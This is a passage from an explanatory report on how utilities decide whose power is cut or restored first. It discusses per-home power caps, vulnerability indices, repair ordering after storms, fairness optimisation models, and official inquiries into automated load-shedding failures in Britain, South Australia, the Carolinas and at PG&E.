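They also included the layout of the wires, which limits how fair any answer can be. In one of their examples, three homes each need 2 kilowatts and the supply is 4. The first home gets its power through the second's connection, and the third has its own line. If the utility could switch the homes independently, each could be on two-thirds of the time. Because of the wiring, the best it can do is keep the second home on all the time and each of the others on half the time.

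### Capping every home

Some of the unfairness comes from switching off whole feeders, and better switches could remove that part. With load limiting, smart meters cap how much power each home can draw, so nobody has to lose power completely.

In *Smart Power Limits*, Reguant and Wagner (2026) studied this with hourly readings from nearly 1.3 million Spanish homes between January 2016 and April 2017. Spanish households already pay for a maximum power level. If a home stays above it, the breaker trips, and someone has to switch off some appliances before reconnecting. In a shortage, the utility could lower the maximum for a few hours.

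A cap on each home's power use can affect fewer homes than a random blackout that saves the same amount. Suppose that eight homes use 0.5 kilowatts each, one uses 2 and one uses 4, for a total of 10. To save 2 kilowatts, a random blackout has to cut off two homes on average, while a 2-kilowatt cap affects only the heaviest user. In general, the cap affects fewer homes if those above it exceed it, on average, by more than the average use across all homes.

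Reguant and Wagner simulated caps on each home's power from 0.25 to 1.5 kilowatts and compared them with a blackout that cut 5% of household demand. At 0.25 kilowatts, roughly enough for a refrigerator, some lights and a phone charger, the utility would have to cap two homes for every one that a blackout would cut off. At 1.5 kilowatts it would have to cap nine, but most would already be below the limit, and fewer homes would notice than in a blackout.

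Applying the generous 1.5-kilowatt cap to every home would save about 13% of household demand, or 6.5% of total demand if homes use half of all electricity. ERCOT ordered cuts of 14% to 28% in February 2021. Cuts that large would require a much tighter cap or large cuts to businesses as well. But even a fairly tight cap could make a great difference in a freeze, because a gas furnace needs only a few hundred watts to run its fan.

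In data on real household incomes, the choice between equal amounts and equal percentages changed which households were more likely to exceed their cap. Richer households were more likely to exceed a cap that was the same for every home, because they used more power. When the cap was a percentage of the maximum that each household paid for, poorer households were more likely to exceed it, because they had chosen a maximum close to their actual use to save money. But a high equal cap can affect poorer households most around Madrid, where they more often have electric heating.

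Light users clearly gain from replacing blackouts with caps. Heavy users have their power limited more often, but they never lose it entirely. In one standard model of risk that Reguant and Wagner use, everyone prefers the caps if people are risk-averse enough, but this result follows mainly from the model's assumption that having no power at all is infinitely bad.

These are simulations, in which every home over the limit drops exactly to it. In practice some people would trip the breaker and lose power, and anyone who was out or couldn't reach the switch would have an ordinary blackout. That could be fatal for someone on a ventilator. The utility could exempt that person's meter, and if one home in 500 has such equipment, 99.8% of homes would stay in the scheme. A utility that can switch only whole feeders can't exempt a single home, so the conflict between protecting ventilator users and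 having enough load to cut comes mostly from coarse switches.

The main obstacle is that the meters and the systems behind them may not be able to handle so many commands at once. A French trial in 2024 covered 115,000 customers, and Eskom has been piloting the same technology in South Africa.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

Vertical fairness needs a measure of vulnerability, but utilities rarely know much about individual customers. Researchers therefore tend to use an index that scores each neighbourhood on census data such as income, age and housing.

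*Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky et al., 2024) tests whether such an index protects the right people. It combines a synthetic model of the Texas grid with real census data and wildfire risks for five days in June 2021. In the simulation, the utility switches off risky power lines to prevent fires and has $1 billion to bury some of them. One set of rules directs 40% of the money, or 40% of the reduction in outages, to neighbourhoods that an index classes as disadvantaged. Another minimises the percentage of electricity demand that goes unmet in the worst-affected racial or ethnic group.

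| Rule | Demand lost, all residents | Demand lost, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Minimise total loss | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Minimise total loss, with 40% for disadvantaged areas | 0.35% to 0.45% | 0.88% to 1.41% |
| Minimise the worst-affected group's loss | 0.41% to 0.53% | 0.75% to 0.79% |

Three of the four versions of the 40% rule left Indigenous residents worse off than they would have been without a rule. Even where they are most numerous, they make up less than 5% of a neighbourhood's population, so their poverty hardly affects its average score. Pollack and colleagues call this the "curse of aggregation". The 40% rule probably also directed money to places where burying lines is expensive, which left less for the rest of the network.

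A rule that focused on the worst-affected group helped Indigenous residents but raised total losses by 25% to 60%. The extra losses amounted to at most 0.2% of the power served. Both figures are accurate, so opponents of the rule could cite the first and supporters the second. A US utility that allocated power explicitly by race would probably face a legal challenge, so the result is most useful as a benchmark for other rules.

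An index has the same weakness for medical need. A rich suburb scores as resilient even if one of its residents depends on an oxygen machine. A register of medical need would be more accurate for the people on it, but people who never applied would miss out, like most of the South African households eligible for free basic electricity. A utility could use an index to find areas where few people have registered and send staff there, instead of using it to decide who loses power.

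### Does a formula settle the argument?

Critics can fairly object that choosing the measure and the weights is itself the contested judgment. In the example, lowering the residential district's weight from 4 to 2 raises its cut from 2 megawatts to 3.75, and no experiment can show which weight is right. De Carvalho and colleagues make the same complaint about α, saying that it is unclear what value to use or how much changing it alters the result.

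Whether a limit that looks neutral works can depend on how many blocks customers are divided into. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024) suggests that no block should suffer more than a fixed share of the total cut in power, such as 20%. This prevents the worst concentrations when there are ten blocks, but it is impossible to satisfy with three, because three shares of 20% add up to only 60%.

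The usual reply is that a formula at least makes the judgment visible. A weight of 4 means the utility treats a 10% cut in the residential district as just as bad as a 40% cut in the industrial one. People can disagree with that, ask for a different number and see what would change, which they can't do with a list of feeders that an engineer drew up from experience.

This reply has merit, but the public is no more likely to see a number in a settings file than a feeder list. A formula can also make a judgment look like a technical result, especially if the report gives only a low Gini coefficient and omits whether the engineer applied the formula to the power served or the power cut.

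Formulas are more convincing for ruling out bad allocations than for finding the best one. In the three-district example, the least-cost rule comes last on the Gini coefficient, max-min fairness and the weighted measure, so people who disagree about fairness could still agree to reject it. Choosing a fairer option sometimes means giving up very little. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, point out that utilities can often reduce wildfire risk by about the same amount by shutting off many different combinations of lines, each of which cuts off different communities. A utility that has cut power to the same valley three times in a season could therefore choose another combination.

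If a utility adopts a formula, it should publish what the formula would do in a few realistic shortages, district by district, next to the results of two or three alternatives. Most residents could say what they think of a rule that leaves their district without power for twice as long as the district next door, even though few could say whether α should be 1 or 2.

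## Whose power comes back first after a storm?

In the shortages described so far, most lines were working, but there was too little power to send through them. After a hurricane or an ice storm, there is usually enough power, but many lines are down and the utility has too few crews to repair them all at once. Sending a crew to one street leaves another waiting, sometimes for weeks.

### The usual sequence

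Crews start with high-voltage lines and substations, because no one downstream of a failed substation can get power until crews repair it. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, officials made the capital, San Juan, a priority. But the storm had damaged the nearby power plant, and most of the island's remaining generating capacity was in the south. Crews had to repair long-distance lines first, and outages in the north and east continued through December, according to Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*.

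Critical facilities come next. These are mostly the hospitals and water works that utilities also try to keep off their shedding lists. After that, crews go wherever each deployment reconnects the most customers. *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition* describes these two tiers as the current policy of electric utilities. Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, add a step between them, in which utilities reconnect commercial and industrial firms before households.

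Utilities reconnect single houses last. In much of the United States, the homeowner owns the mast and meter box on the outside wall, and if they are damaged, has to hire an electrician to fix them before the utility will reconnect the house. A family that can't afford the repair may still be without power after the rest of the street has it back.

### One crew and two broken lines

Suppose a utility has one crew and two broken lines. Line A serves 2,000 customers and takes 4 hours to repair, while Line B serves 60 customers and takes 6 hours.

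| Order | A's customers wait | B's customers wait | Customer-hours of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 4 hours | 10 hours | 8,600 |
| B first | 10 hours | 6 hours | 20,360 |

Starting with B would save its customers 4 hours each, or 240 customer-hours in total, but would add 12,000 customer-hours of outage for A's customers. B should therefore go first only if an hour without power matters more than 50 times as much for each of B's customers as for each of A's.

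Comparing how many customers each repair reconnects per hour of work gives the same answer more quickly. Line A reconnects 500 and line B reconnects 10, a ratio of 50 to 1. With one crew and any number of separate repairs, the total customer-hours without power are lowest if the crew starts with the repair that reconnects the most customers per hour and works down the list.

Adding up hours understates the harm to B's customers if the tenth hour without power is worse than the first. But even if harm grows with the square of the wait, the threshold falls only from 50 to about 44.

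A ventilator might justify a weight of 50, but changing the order of repairs is a poor way to help the person who uses it, because even the first repairs may come too late. According to *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition*, people with medical devices at home accounted for about one in five hospital admissions within 24 hours of the 2003 New York blackout.

The rule is hard to fault in any one storm. But because the number of customers on a line hardly changes from year to year, B's customers will come last after the next storm too. A utility that rotates outages can move a group to the back of the queue once it has had its outage, but the repair rule doesn't account for who waited longest last time.

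It also turns small disadvantages into large ones. Suppose line B is two hours' drive away, and ten lines like A are ahead of it. The crew spends 40 hours on those ten, 2 on the road and 6 on the repair, so B's customers wait 48 hours. The drive accounts for only 2 of those hours, but it also raises the weight B's customers would need to go first from 50 to 67, because it adds to the crew time.

A second crew would remove the conflict in the two-line example, since B would be back in 6 hours without delaying A. This is a large part of why utilities borrow line workers from each other after big storms.

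### Who waits longest?

Román and colleagues used satellite data to compare Puerto Rico's lights in the six months after Hurricane Maria with their level before the storm. They converted the missing light into days, so a place with half its usual light for 60 days counts as having lost 30 days of power. By this measure, rural municipalities lost an average of 131 days of power and urban ones 115. Outages of more than 120 days affected 41% of rural municipalities and 29% of urban ones.

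Recovery times differed within municipalities, although the researchers had expected neighbouring districts to recover together. The urban area of Ponce, on the south coast, lost 96 days of power, while the rest of the municipality lost 148. In San Juan, 4% of census block groups recovered fully in less than 60 days, mostly on public or government land, and 3% had not recovered after 120 days. In 93% of the island's municipalities, the less densely built neighbourhoods waited longer.

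Poorer people often lived in those neighbourhoods, and households that got their power back in the first two months earned almost twice as much as those that waited longer. Román and colleagues explain that newer, richer developments often have underground lines and a single connection point, so one repair can reconnect the whole community. Older, poorer districts of low houses tend to have overhead lines and several connection points. A dispatcher who ranked repairs only by customers reconnected per crew-hour, without knowing anyone's income, would still reach the richer development first. In Mayagüez and two other municipalities, poorer residents lived closer to the centre or in blocks of flats, and the same rule helped them.

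The satellite mostly detects outdoor lighting, and crews often reconnect street lamps after schools, hospitals and businesses. The figures therefore probably overstate how long some people were without power at home.

For the mainland, Ganz and colleagues combined data from eight hurricanes between 2017 and 2020, which hit 588 counties in nine southeastern states. They timed each county's outage from its peak until fewer than 5% of customers were still without power. They compared counties with similar wind speeds, flood risk, population and numbers of customers who lost power, and allowed for the influence of neighbouring counties. Each ten-percentile-point rise on a scale of poverty, unemployment and similar disadvantages was associated with an outage about 6.1%, or 170 minutes, longer.

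They found no significant link with a county's racial make-up, housing or household types, though they warn that county averages may be too coarse to show one. The link with poverty also varied by storm. It ran in the expected direction in seven of the eight storms, but was clearly distinguishable from chance only in Michael and Sally, and it was reversed in Isaias.

The study stops measuring while the last 5% of customers are still without power, so it leaves out those who wait longest. For CenterPoint, the utility that owns Houston's wires, 5% of customers is more than 100,000 homes and businesses. Hurricane Beryl cut off about 2.2 million CenterPoint customers in July 2024. The company reconnected roughly half of them in the first two or three days, but the last waited in dangerous heat until about 19 July, 11 days after the storm.

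Customers also couldn't see where they stood in the queue, because CenterPoint's online outage map had been out of service since a storm in May. People resorted to the app of Whataburger, a hamburger chain, which showed which restaurants were open. CenterPoint had leased about $800 million worth of mobile generators, but the biggest were meant for load shedding and were too cumbersome to move around a damaged city.

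### Is it the order, or the damage?

An area can have a long wait for reasons other than low priority. It may be hard to reach, the storm may have hit it harder, or its equipment may already have been old and fragile. These causes have different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

There is evidence for all of them in Puerto Rico. Districts in the southwest, where gusts stayed below 95 miles an hour, lost power for fewer than 88 days, while three harder-hit districts lost it for more than 105. Ponce had recently upgraded its distribution system and added backup supply, and its district recovered 60% of its light within days. Waits also rose steadily with travel time to the nearest city, partly because the remote interior is mountainous and landslides blocked the roads. The best evidence for deliberate priority is that denser neighbourhoods got power back sooner than others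 in the same municipality, even though they were about equally remote and went through much the same storm. But the type of wiring also varied with density, so it may explain some of the difference.

Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues tried to separate the stages of an outage in *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (2026). They used satellite images of 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024, including Helene and Milton, to look at whether each census tract lost power, how much light it lost, and how much of that light had returned after 30 days. They left out Beryl for lack of satellite data, and Maria because their social vulnerability index did not fit Puerto Rico's census geography.

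The clearest gap was in who lost power in the first place. For each ten-point rise in a tract's percentile for minority population and limited English, the chance of an outage rose by 3.5 percentage points. Adjusting for tree cover and paved surfaces reduced that to 0.7 points. In the main analysis, the link between minority population and recovery was too weak to distinguish from chance. Tracts with more mobile homes, crowded housing and households without cars recovered slightly more slowly. Two tracts 50 points apart on this combined measure would differ by about 2 percentage points in the light they had regained after a month, when the average tract had regained 77%.

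An and Kim (2025), in *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice*, attribute more of the disparity to restoration. They used 18 months of daily outage records by ZIP code from California, Texas and Georgia. Denser places generally had shorter interruptions, as expected under the usual rule, but Black, Hispanic and low-income communities had more severe outages than white and richer communities of similar density. They found little sign that hazard-prone locations or past neglect of the grid explained the difference.

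These results conflict less than they seem. A measure taken 30 days after a hurricane will miss most delays of a day or two, and certainly the 170 minutes that Ganz and colleagues found. Lim and colleagues are probably right that much of the inequality exists before repairs begin, but their data can't rule out a modest further gap in the first week.

None of these studies observed a dispatcher's decisions. Ganz and colleagues controlled for the number of customers cut off, which is a weak measure of damage. A thousand customers can lose power because of one fallen branch or 40 broken poles, and the poles take far longer to repair. Old poles and untrimmed trees in poorer counties could therefore produce their result even if utilities sent crews in a neutral order.

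Utilities could answer much of this from their own repair logs. The time from when a fault is reported to when a crew arrives mainly reflects priority and distance, while the time from arrival to reconnection mainly reflects damage and the state of the equipment. If poorer districts wait longer for a crew, the utility should look at its dispatch rule. If crews arrive promptly but then need two days to restore power, new poles would help more than a new dispatch rule.

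### How far can a utility change the order?

Ganz and colleagues accept that putting vulnerable communities first could make outages longer overall. *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer*, an article in The Conversation about their study, suggests that utilities experiment with recovery routines that account for vulnerability without substantially affecting the average wait.

They can do this when two repairs are nearly tied. Suppose two lines each need 3 hours of work, and one serves 300 customers and the other 280. Repairing the larger first results in 2,580 customer-hours without power, and repairing the smaller first results in 2,640, which is 2% more. If the smaller line's customers waited longest after the last storm, or are mostly old people, 2% is a small increase to accept for restoring their power first. A utility could apply this as a tie-breaking rule without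 any new software. The rule would not help line B in the earlier example, which is far from a tie.

For larger changes, researchers have begun to build fairness into the planning software. Mao and colleagues, whose fairness formulas appeared in the previous section, plan the repairs and divide the available power in a single calculation. In their test case, a disaster breaks six lines of a standard 33-point network at 8 a.m., and ten workers have 24 hours to fix them. The repairs need 205 worker-hours, so finishing them takes most of the day. The breaks split the network into seven areas. One is still connected to the main grid, three have some generation of their own, and three have no power.

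The cheapest plan first restores power to two of the dark areas, then to a large area that has some local power but not enough. The third dark area, which has low demand and no generators, stays dark for 17 hours. The max-min plan, which gives the worst-served area as much power as possible, moves that area's repair up to third and cuts its blackout to 10 hours. But parts of the large area then have deeper power cuts between 5 and 11 p.m., when solar output has faded.

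Sharing the power differently could not have had the same effect as that change in the repair order. A place without power for 17 of 24 hours can get at most 7/24 of a full day's service, or 29%, even if the software then gives it everything it needs. If the outage lasts 10 hours, the limit is 14/24, or 58%.

Other inequalities can be removed by dividing the available power differently, without sending repair crews elsewhere. In the evening, some connected areas depend on the same limited supply from solar panels and batteries. Mao and colleagues gave each point a vulnerability score from 1 to 5 and compared two plans with identical repair schedules. The plan with more freedom to follow the scores shifted more of the evening's cuts onto points with a score of 1, while a point with a score of 5 kept its full supply.

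The cost of fairness varies a great deal between the plans:

| Plan | Average service at the worst-served place | Extra cost | Fall in electricity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 29% | None | None |
| Equal service, with a cap on extra cost | 42% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Max-min | 58% | 52.4% | 5.8% |
| Equal service, α = 2, no cap | 58% | 87.7% | 9.7% |
| Vulnerability scores, with 75% of the α = 2 service guaranteed | 58% | 76.5% | 8.4% |

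"Cost" here means $73 for each megawatt-hour delivered plus an assumed loss to customers of $2,000 for each one not delivered. It excludes wages. These figures imply that the cheapest plan fails to deliver roughly 5 of the 74 megawatt-hours customers want that day, and the max-min plan about 9. That is why a fall of less than 6% in the electricity delivered can raise the cost by more than half.

The second row looks like the best bargain. For 8.6% more, the worst-served place gets the equivalent of 10 hours of full service instead of 7. The researchers tried caps of 25%, 40% and 50%, and all three gave this result. A line reconnects people only when it is fully repaired, so a slightly larger budget often makes no difference. The cheapest plan that provides 14 hours costs 52.4% extra, just above the highest cap. A manager who tested only those three caps might conclude that spending more on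 fairness would not help.

Guaranteeing every point a minimum level of service can also make the worst shortfall larger. Mao and colleagues calculated a weighted shortfall for each point by multiplying its score by its hours of missing service. With no guaranteed minimum, the largest weighted shortfall fell from 65 to 45 as the cap rose from 25% to 50%. When every point had to keep at least 75% of its service under the equal-service plan, the largest shortfall stayed at 70 under all three caps. For a place with the top score, a weighted shortfall of 45 means 9 hours without power, and 70 means 14.

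### Dividing the territory among crews

Another approach is to change where crews work, so that fewer places wait behind a long list of larger jobs. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026) give each crew its own territory and draw the boundaries so that every territory has the same expected number of failures.

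Assigning each fault to the nearest depot would overload depots in trouble-prone areas, so the method gives each crew a weight, w. Each fault goes to the crew with the smallest value of squared distance from its base to the fault, minus w. If two crews are based 10 kilometres apart and have equal weights, the boundary between their areas is halfway. If the first crew's weight is larger by 20, the boundary moves to 6 kilometres from that crew's base, and the crew takes on more of the work. The software adjusts the weights until the expected workloads match. Dehghani and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that suitable weights always exist.

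The simulation used five crews on three connected 69-point networks, with faults appearing at random places and times. Faults per territory ranged from 58 to 116 under the nearest-depot rule and from 86 to 95 with the adjusted boundaries. Despite this large change in workload, the longest average wait in any territory fell by only 7 minutes, from 4.545 hours to 4.429, while the shortest rose by 12 minutes. About 2% of demand was still unserved after 30 days with the adjusted boundaries, compared with 12% under the nearest-depot rule, which is hard to reconcile with waits that were almost the same.

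Fairness in this method means an equal expected wait wherever a fault occurs. It doesn't account for whether the people waiting are ill. The boundaries balance the number of faults regardless of how many customers each one affects, so a fault on line B would count as much as one on line A. People at the end of a rural line might well prefer this to the usual rule, though people in town might not.

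### What a small test network can't show

Both models leave out much of what makes real restorations unequal. Mao and colleagues include no travel time, so areas in their network are remote only in the electrical sense, and nothing represents obstacles like Puerto Rico's mountain roads. They also assume that the utility knows from the first hour where all the damage is and how long each repair will take, although finding the damage after a hurricane can take days. They assign vulnerability scores at random, but real vulnerability tends to cluster in places with older equipment. If the scores reflected that pattern, the conflict between restoring power quickly and prioritizing need could be much sharper than in the test.

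Sharing power more fairly involves only a small tradeoff, but it also depends on equipment that many utilities lack. In the model, the operator can supply any fraction of the demand at each point, which a utility that can switch only whole feeders can't do. Sharing matters in the test only because several areas run for a while on their own solar panels and batteries. Without these, a neighbourhood has no power to share until a crew reconnects it, so nearly all the unfairness comes from the order of repairs, and making that order fairer involves a larger tradeoff.

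The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be used to set budgets. The test shows that the two kinds of unfairness exist and need different remedies, but a utility would have to replay its own past storms to measure how much of each it has.

A project with the city of Tallahassee, Florida, uses that kind of record. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) draws on the city's repair requests after a hurricane. Crews fixed 40% of the outages within two days, but over 12% of residents were without power for more than four days, and lower-income areas tended to wait longer. The researchers are developing AI software to plan repairs more evenly.

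Prediction software tends to be more accurate for groups with more data, often the richer communities, and this can delay repairs in poorer ones. A test network with known repair times would not reveal the problem. Suppose a line in a poor district serves 300 customers and will take 3 hours to repair, a rate of 100 customers an hour. With few past repairs to learn from, the software can only estimate that the job will take between 1 and 5 hours. If it plans for the full 5 hours, the rate drops to 60, and the line is ranked behind another that reconnects 80 customers an hour. The district's customers then wait longer because the utility has fewer records of their street, even though the estimate was right on average and nobody gave the district a lower priority.

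## What has happened when software made the cut, and what does AI change?

Software has been cutting off electricity customers for decades without a person approving each cut. Official inquiries have examined three occasions when this went partly wrong, in Britain, South Australia and the Carolinas. Since 2021, a California utility has set its lines to shut off at the first sign of a fault, which prevents fires but causes more outages. None of these systems was an AI, but an AI operator would take over the same work.

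### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. that Friday, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. The line was working again within 20 seconds, but an offshore wind farm and a gas plant did not maintain their output through the disturbance, and many small generators also shut down. The system operator had about 1,000 megawatts of backup ready, but the grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts of generation. When the frequency, normally 50 hertz in Britain, fell to 48.8, the first of nine stages of under-frequency relays cut off about 900 megawatts of demand.

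UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* puts the number of customers who lost power at 1.1 million. All of them had it back within 45 minutes, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, which brings together government, the regulator and the industry.

The relays did their main job, which no person could have done in time. But they also cut off two hospitals, Newcastle Airport, a water treatment works and the supply to a railway line near Liverpool. Both hospitals switched to backup power.

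The inquiries found that Britain's Grid Code did not require the local network companies to spare anyone from disconnection, and that the industry had never agreed on what counted as an essential service. These problems were more basic than an out-of-date list of critical sites, which is another possible explanation. National Grid, the system operator, wanted a review of the list of sites on the relay scheme, according to Networks' *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards*.

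Ofgem, the energy regulator, found in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that the companies chose the areas to cut in the first stage in very different ways, and that some considered the effects of a cut more carefully than others. A hospital's chance of losing power therefore depended partly on which company's network it was on. Ofgem accepted that a relay usually can't spare a single site, and it expected hospitals and airports to keep backup generators in working order.

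The owners of the wind farm and the gas plant each agreed to pay £4.5 million. Two network companies paid a combined £1.5 million because their systems had reconnected customers before the system operator approved it, which could have lowered the grid's frequency again. Cutting off a hospital broke no rule, so no company had to pay for that.

Engineers designed the relays on the assumption that feeders only consume power, but many feeders now have solar panels or other small generators on them. Suppose the customers on a feeder use 10 megawatts and the panels produce 6. Opening the feeder reduces the load on the grid by only 4 megawatts, but every customer on it still loses power. On 9 August the relays probably disconnected about 550 megawatts of small generators along with the customers. The system operator was paying some of those generators to help restore frequency. The loss of small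 generators is one of several likely reasons the companies cut only about 4% of demand instead of the 5% that the first stage requires.

Ofgem also suspected that some small generators shut down because of manufacturer-programmed settings that neither the owners nor the network companies knew about. Trains had a similar problem. According to UKERC, equipment on two types of commuter train tripped at 49 hertz, and some of the trains could not move again until a technician arrived with a laptop. The train settings caused many people far more trouble than the blackout did, because the railways cancelled 371 services and delays continued into Sunday.

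Ofgem proposed to consider a new licence condition that would require network companies to treat customers fairly during load shedding and to avoid disrupting essential services where possible. It also wanted a review of the relay scheme, including technology that could target non-essential demand.

### South Australia, 8 February 2017

In South Australia the software cut the wrong amount. The temperature in Adelaide had passed 41 degrees that afternoon, demand was above the forecast, and the wind had dropped faster than expected. One of the lines that bring power from Victoria was more than 100 megawatts over its 78-megawatt limit. The market operator, AEMO, has 30 minutes to correct a problem like this, and it could find no generator able to start in time.

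AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017) says that AEMO ordered a cut of 100 megawatts at 6:33 p.m. (times here are Adelaide time). The order went through the transmission company to SA Power Networks, the local utility, which began disconnections at 6:40 and had cut about 300 megawatts by 6:50.

About 90,000 customers lost power, and the utility apologised to 60,000 of them for cutting them off wrongly, according to SBS. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Price above $5000/MWh* attributes the excess disconnections to an error in the utility's load-shedding systems.

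People noticed the mistake quickly, but it took 50 minutes to correct, compared with ten minutes to make. The overloaded line was back within its limit by 6:45, and at 6:48 AEMO confirmed that the cut was about 200 megawatts too large. It allowed the first 100 megawatts back at 7:00 and the rest at 7:10, and heard at 7:38 that everyone had power. Some caution made sense, because reconnecting all 200 megawatts at once could have overloaded the line again.

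The state's energy minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2017) that the load shedding was "completely unnecessary and entirely avoidable", because enough generating capacity was sitting idle. AEMO confirms that a 165-megawatt gas unit was idle, but reports that its owner first said it had no gas for the unit and would need four hours to start it. Two minutes before AEMO ordered the cut, the owner offered to have the unit ready to connect in about an hour. The minister may have been right that someone should have called on it earlier in the day. Whether or not the order was necessary, the software cut off two-thirds of the affected customers needlessly.

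A simple check might have prevented this. In the seven minutes between the order and the first disconnections, the software could have added up the load on the feeders it was about to open, compared the total with the order, and stopped and alerted someone when the two differed by 200 megawatts. That check works only if the utility knows roughly how much power each feeder is carrying, and a fault in those readings could cause the same mistake.

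### The Carolinas, 24 December 2022

Duke Energy's two utilities in North and South Carolina had software for rotating outages that was supposed to restore each group of circuits after 15 to 30 minutes. Duke used it in a real emergency on the morning of Christmas Eve, when temperatures were around 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11 Celsius). About 500,000 customers lost power, according to WFAE's *'We own what happened'* (2023), and an official told regulators that the company had never needed rolling outages before.

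The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* (2023) reconstructs how the tool failed at both utilities.

| Time | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6:27 a.m. | Tool cuts 400 MW | |
| 6:50 a.m. | | Tool cuts 600 MW |
| 6:57 a.m. | | Tool stops responding as it tries to reconnect customers; staff disable it |
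| 7:00 to 7:01 a.m. | Tool cuts another 600 MW | |
| 7:10 a.m. | | Control centre orders another 200 MW, which staff cut by hand |
| 7:52 a.m. | | Staff cut about 111 MW on the transmission system |
| 7:54 a.m. | Tool fails when asked for another 300 MW; staff disable it | |

Staff then had to reconnect circuits by hand. Duke's orders to shed load ended at about 10 a.m., but many customers didn't get power back until the afternoon. In South Carolina the average outage lasted just under three hours, and some lasted more than ten. The inquiry found that about 5% of customers got power back after 4 p.m., although officials said everyone had it by then. The last customers got it back at 7:34 on Christmas morning.

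Duke had tested the tool only in simulation, because a test on the live network would have meant switching off real customers. It had never simulated cuts as large as these. A software update had also caused conflicts with other Duke programs. The company has since installed a patch, which it tested in simulation.

The tool cut power but failed to restore it, which is why the failure hurt customers more than the grid. Suppose a shortage lasts four hours and one group in ten has to be off at any time. With half-hour turns, eight groups lose power for half an hour each. If the rotation stops, one group loses power for all four hours and the other nine keep theirs. The grid gets the same relief either way, so an operator watching only frequency and reserves would see no difference. Duke's rotation stopped because of a software fault, whereas Texas utilities had lost theirs in 2021 because the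 cut was too big.

Customers were also poorly informed when staff took over from the software. Duke posted its first notice of the rotating outages at 7:25, about an hour after they began. It also told customers to expect power back in 30 to 60 minutes, which was wrong because the tool had failed.

Another decision that morning got much less attention. Shortly after 5 a.m., an independent 501-megawatt plant that supplied several towns' utilities tripped, and it stayed off until after 10. Those utilities had no replacement power, so Duke supplied it. Duke's rules allowed it to cut them off, but it said it had no practical way to do this in time. Duke's own customers, whose circuits were in the tool, therefore lost power partly because another company's plant had failed. Nobody seems to have chosen this outcome, which resulted from the limits on what circuits the software could reach.

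### California's fast-trip settings

In California, the software mostly does what its owner wants. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies much of the north and centre of the state. One of its lines started the Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people, and claims over fires led the company to file for bankruptcy the next year.

When a branch touches a power line, a fuse on that stretch normally blows and only the nearby customers lose power. But the fuse takes a moment to act, which is long enough to start a fire in dry grass. PG&E explains that fast-trip settings make a device further up the line shut off the power within a tenth of a second. Because the device is further up, more people lose power. Crews must then look for the cause before they reconnect anyone, since restoring power to a damaged line can start a fire. On a long rural line, this can take hours. Filsinger Energy Partners'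 *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) reviewed 39 recent ignitions, five of which began when power came back on to a line that vegetation had damaged.

PG&E first piloted the settings in 2021 on 11,500 miles of line, 45% of its distribution lines in high-risk areas. It reported 80% fewer reportable ignitions on those circuits than in the previous three years, but also nearly 600 outages, which affected more than 650,000 customers. PG&E says the settings now cover 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers.

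PG&E now puts the benefit at a 65% reduction in ignitions. Its *EPSS fact sheet* (2025) explains in a footnote that this compares days of elevated fire risk with the average for 2018 to 2020. The comparison can't separate the effect of the settings from that of everything else PG&E did in those years, such as trimming trees and replacing poles. But the settings probably account for much of the reduction, because it is large and the mechanism is simple. Filsinger Energy Partners, which monitors PG&E for the state, reports that ignitions from all PG&E equipment fell from 1,382 in 2021 to 879 in 2025. No fire started by PG&E equipment in 2025 burned more than 100 acres.

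Leaving out the worst days, the average PG&E customer was without power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025, which still puts the company in the worst quarter of US utilities. Fast-trip settings can't explain the whole increase, because it started years before the pilot. Over the past few years, PG&E has also reduced the number of customers affected by the average fast-trip outage by 15% and the outage's length by 29%, which together imply roughly 40% fewer customer-hours per outage.

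The people who lose power are also the most likely to lose their homes in a fire, so many of them might accept the tradeoff if someone asked. RCRC (2023), which represents California's rural counties, does not oppose reasonable use of the settings, but it objects that rural places often lack the means to cope with frequent outages without warning, and that PG&E was coming to rely on the settings as a long-term measure. Burying lines instead is expensive. PG&E planned to have buried about 1,600 miles by the end of 2026, less than 4% of the mileage that the settings cover.

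PG&E chose the settings itself. The state's utility commission allowed the pilot, and its president wrote to the company in October 2021 to complain that the outages came with no notice and could last for days. State officials have since reviewed the settings as part of utilities' wildfire plans, but in 2023 RCRC was still asking for uniform rules for using them. PG&E has an incentive to make the settings too sensitive, since it can owe billions for a fire but very little for an outage. A regulator should decide how many outages a prevented fire is worth.

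Planned shutoffs are more visible than fast-trip outages. PG&E switches off lines before a windstorm, based on forecasts, and customers usually get a warning. One such shutoff in October 2019 affected more than 900,000 customers. PG&E's *PSPS Post-Event Report* (2026) calls planned shutoffs a last resort and follows a template that the California Public Utilities Commission requires. The commission set up a standard report on fast-trip outages for the three large private utilities only on 13 August 2026, in its *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026). RCRC, which had campaigned for years to make these outages more visible, welcomed the decision.

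### AI in control rooms in 2026

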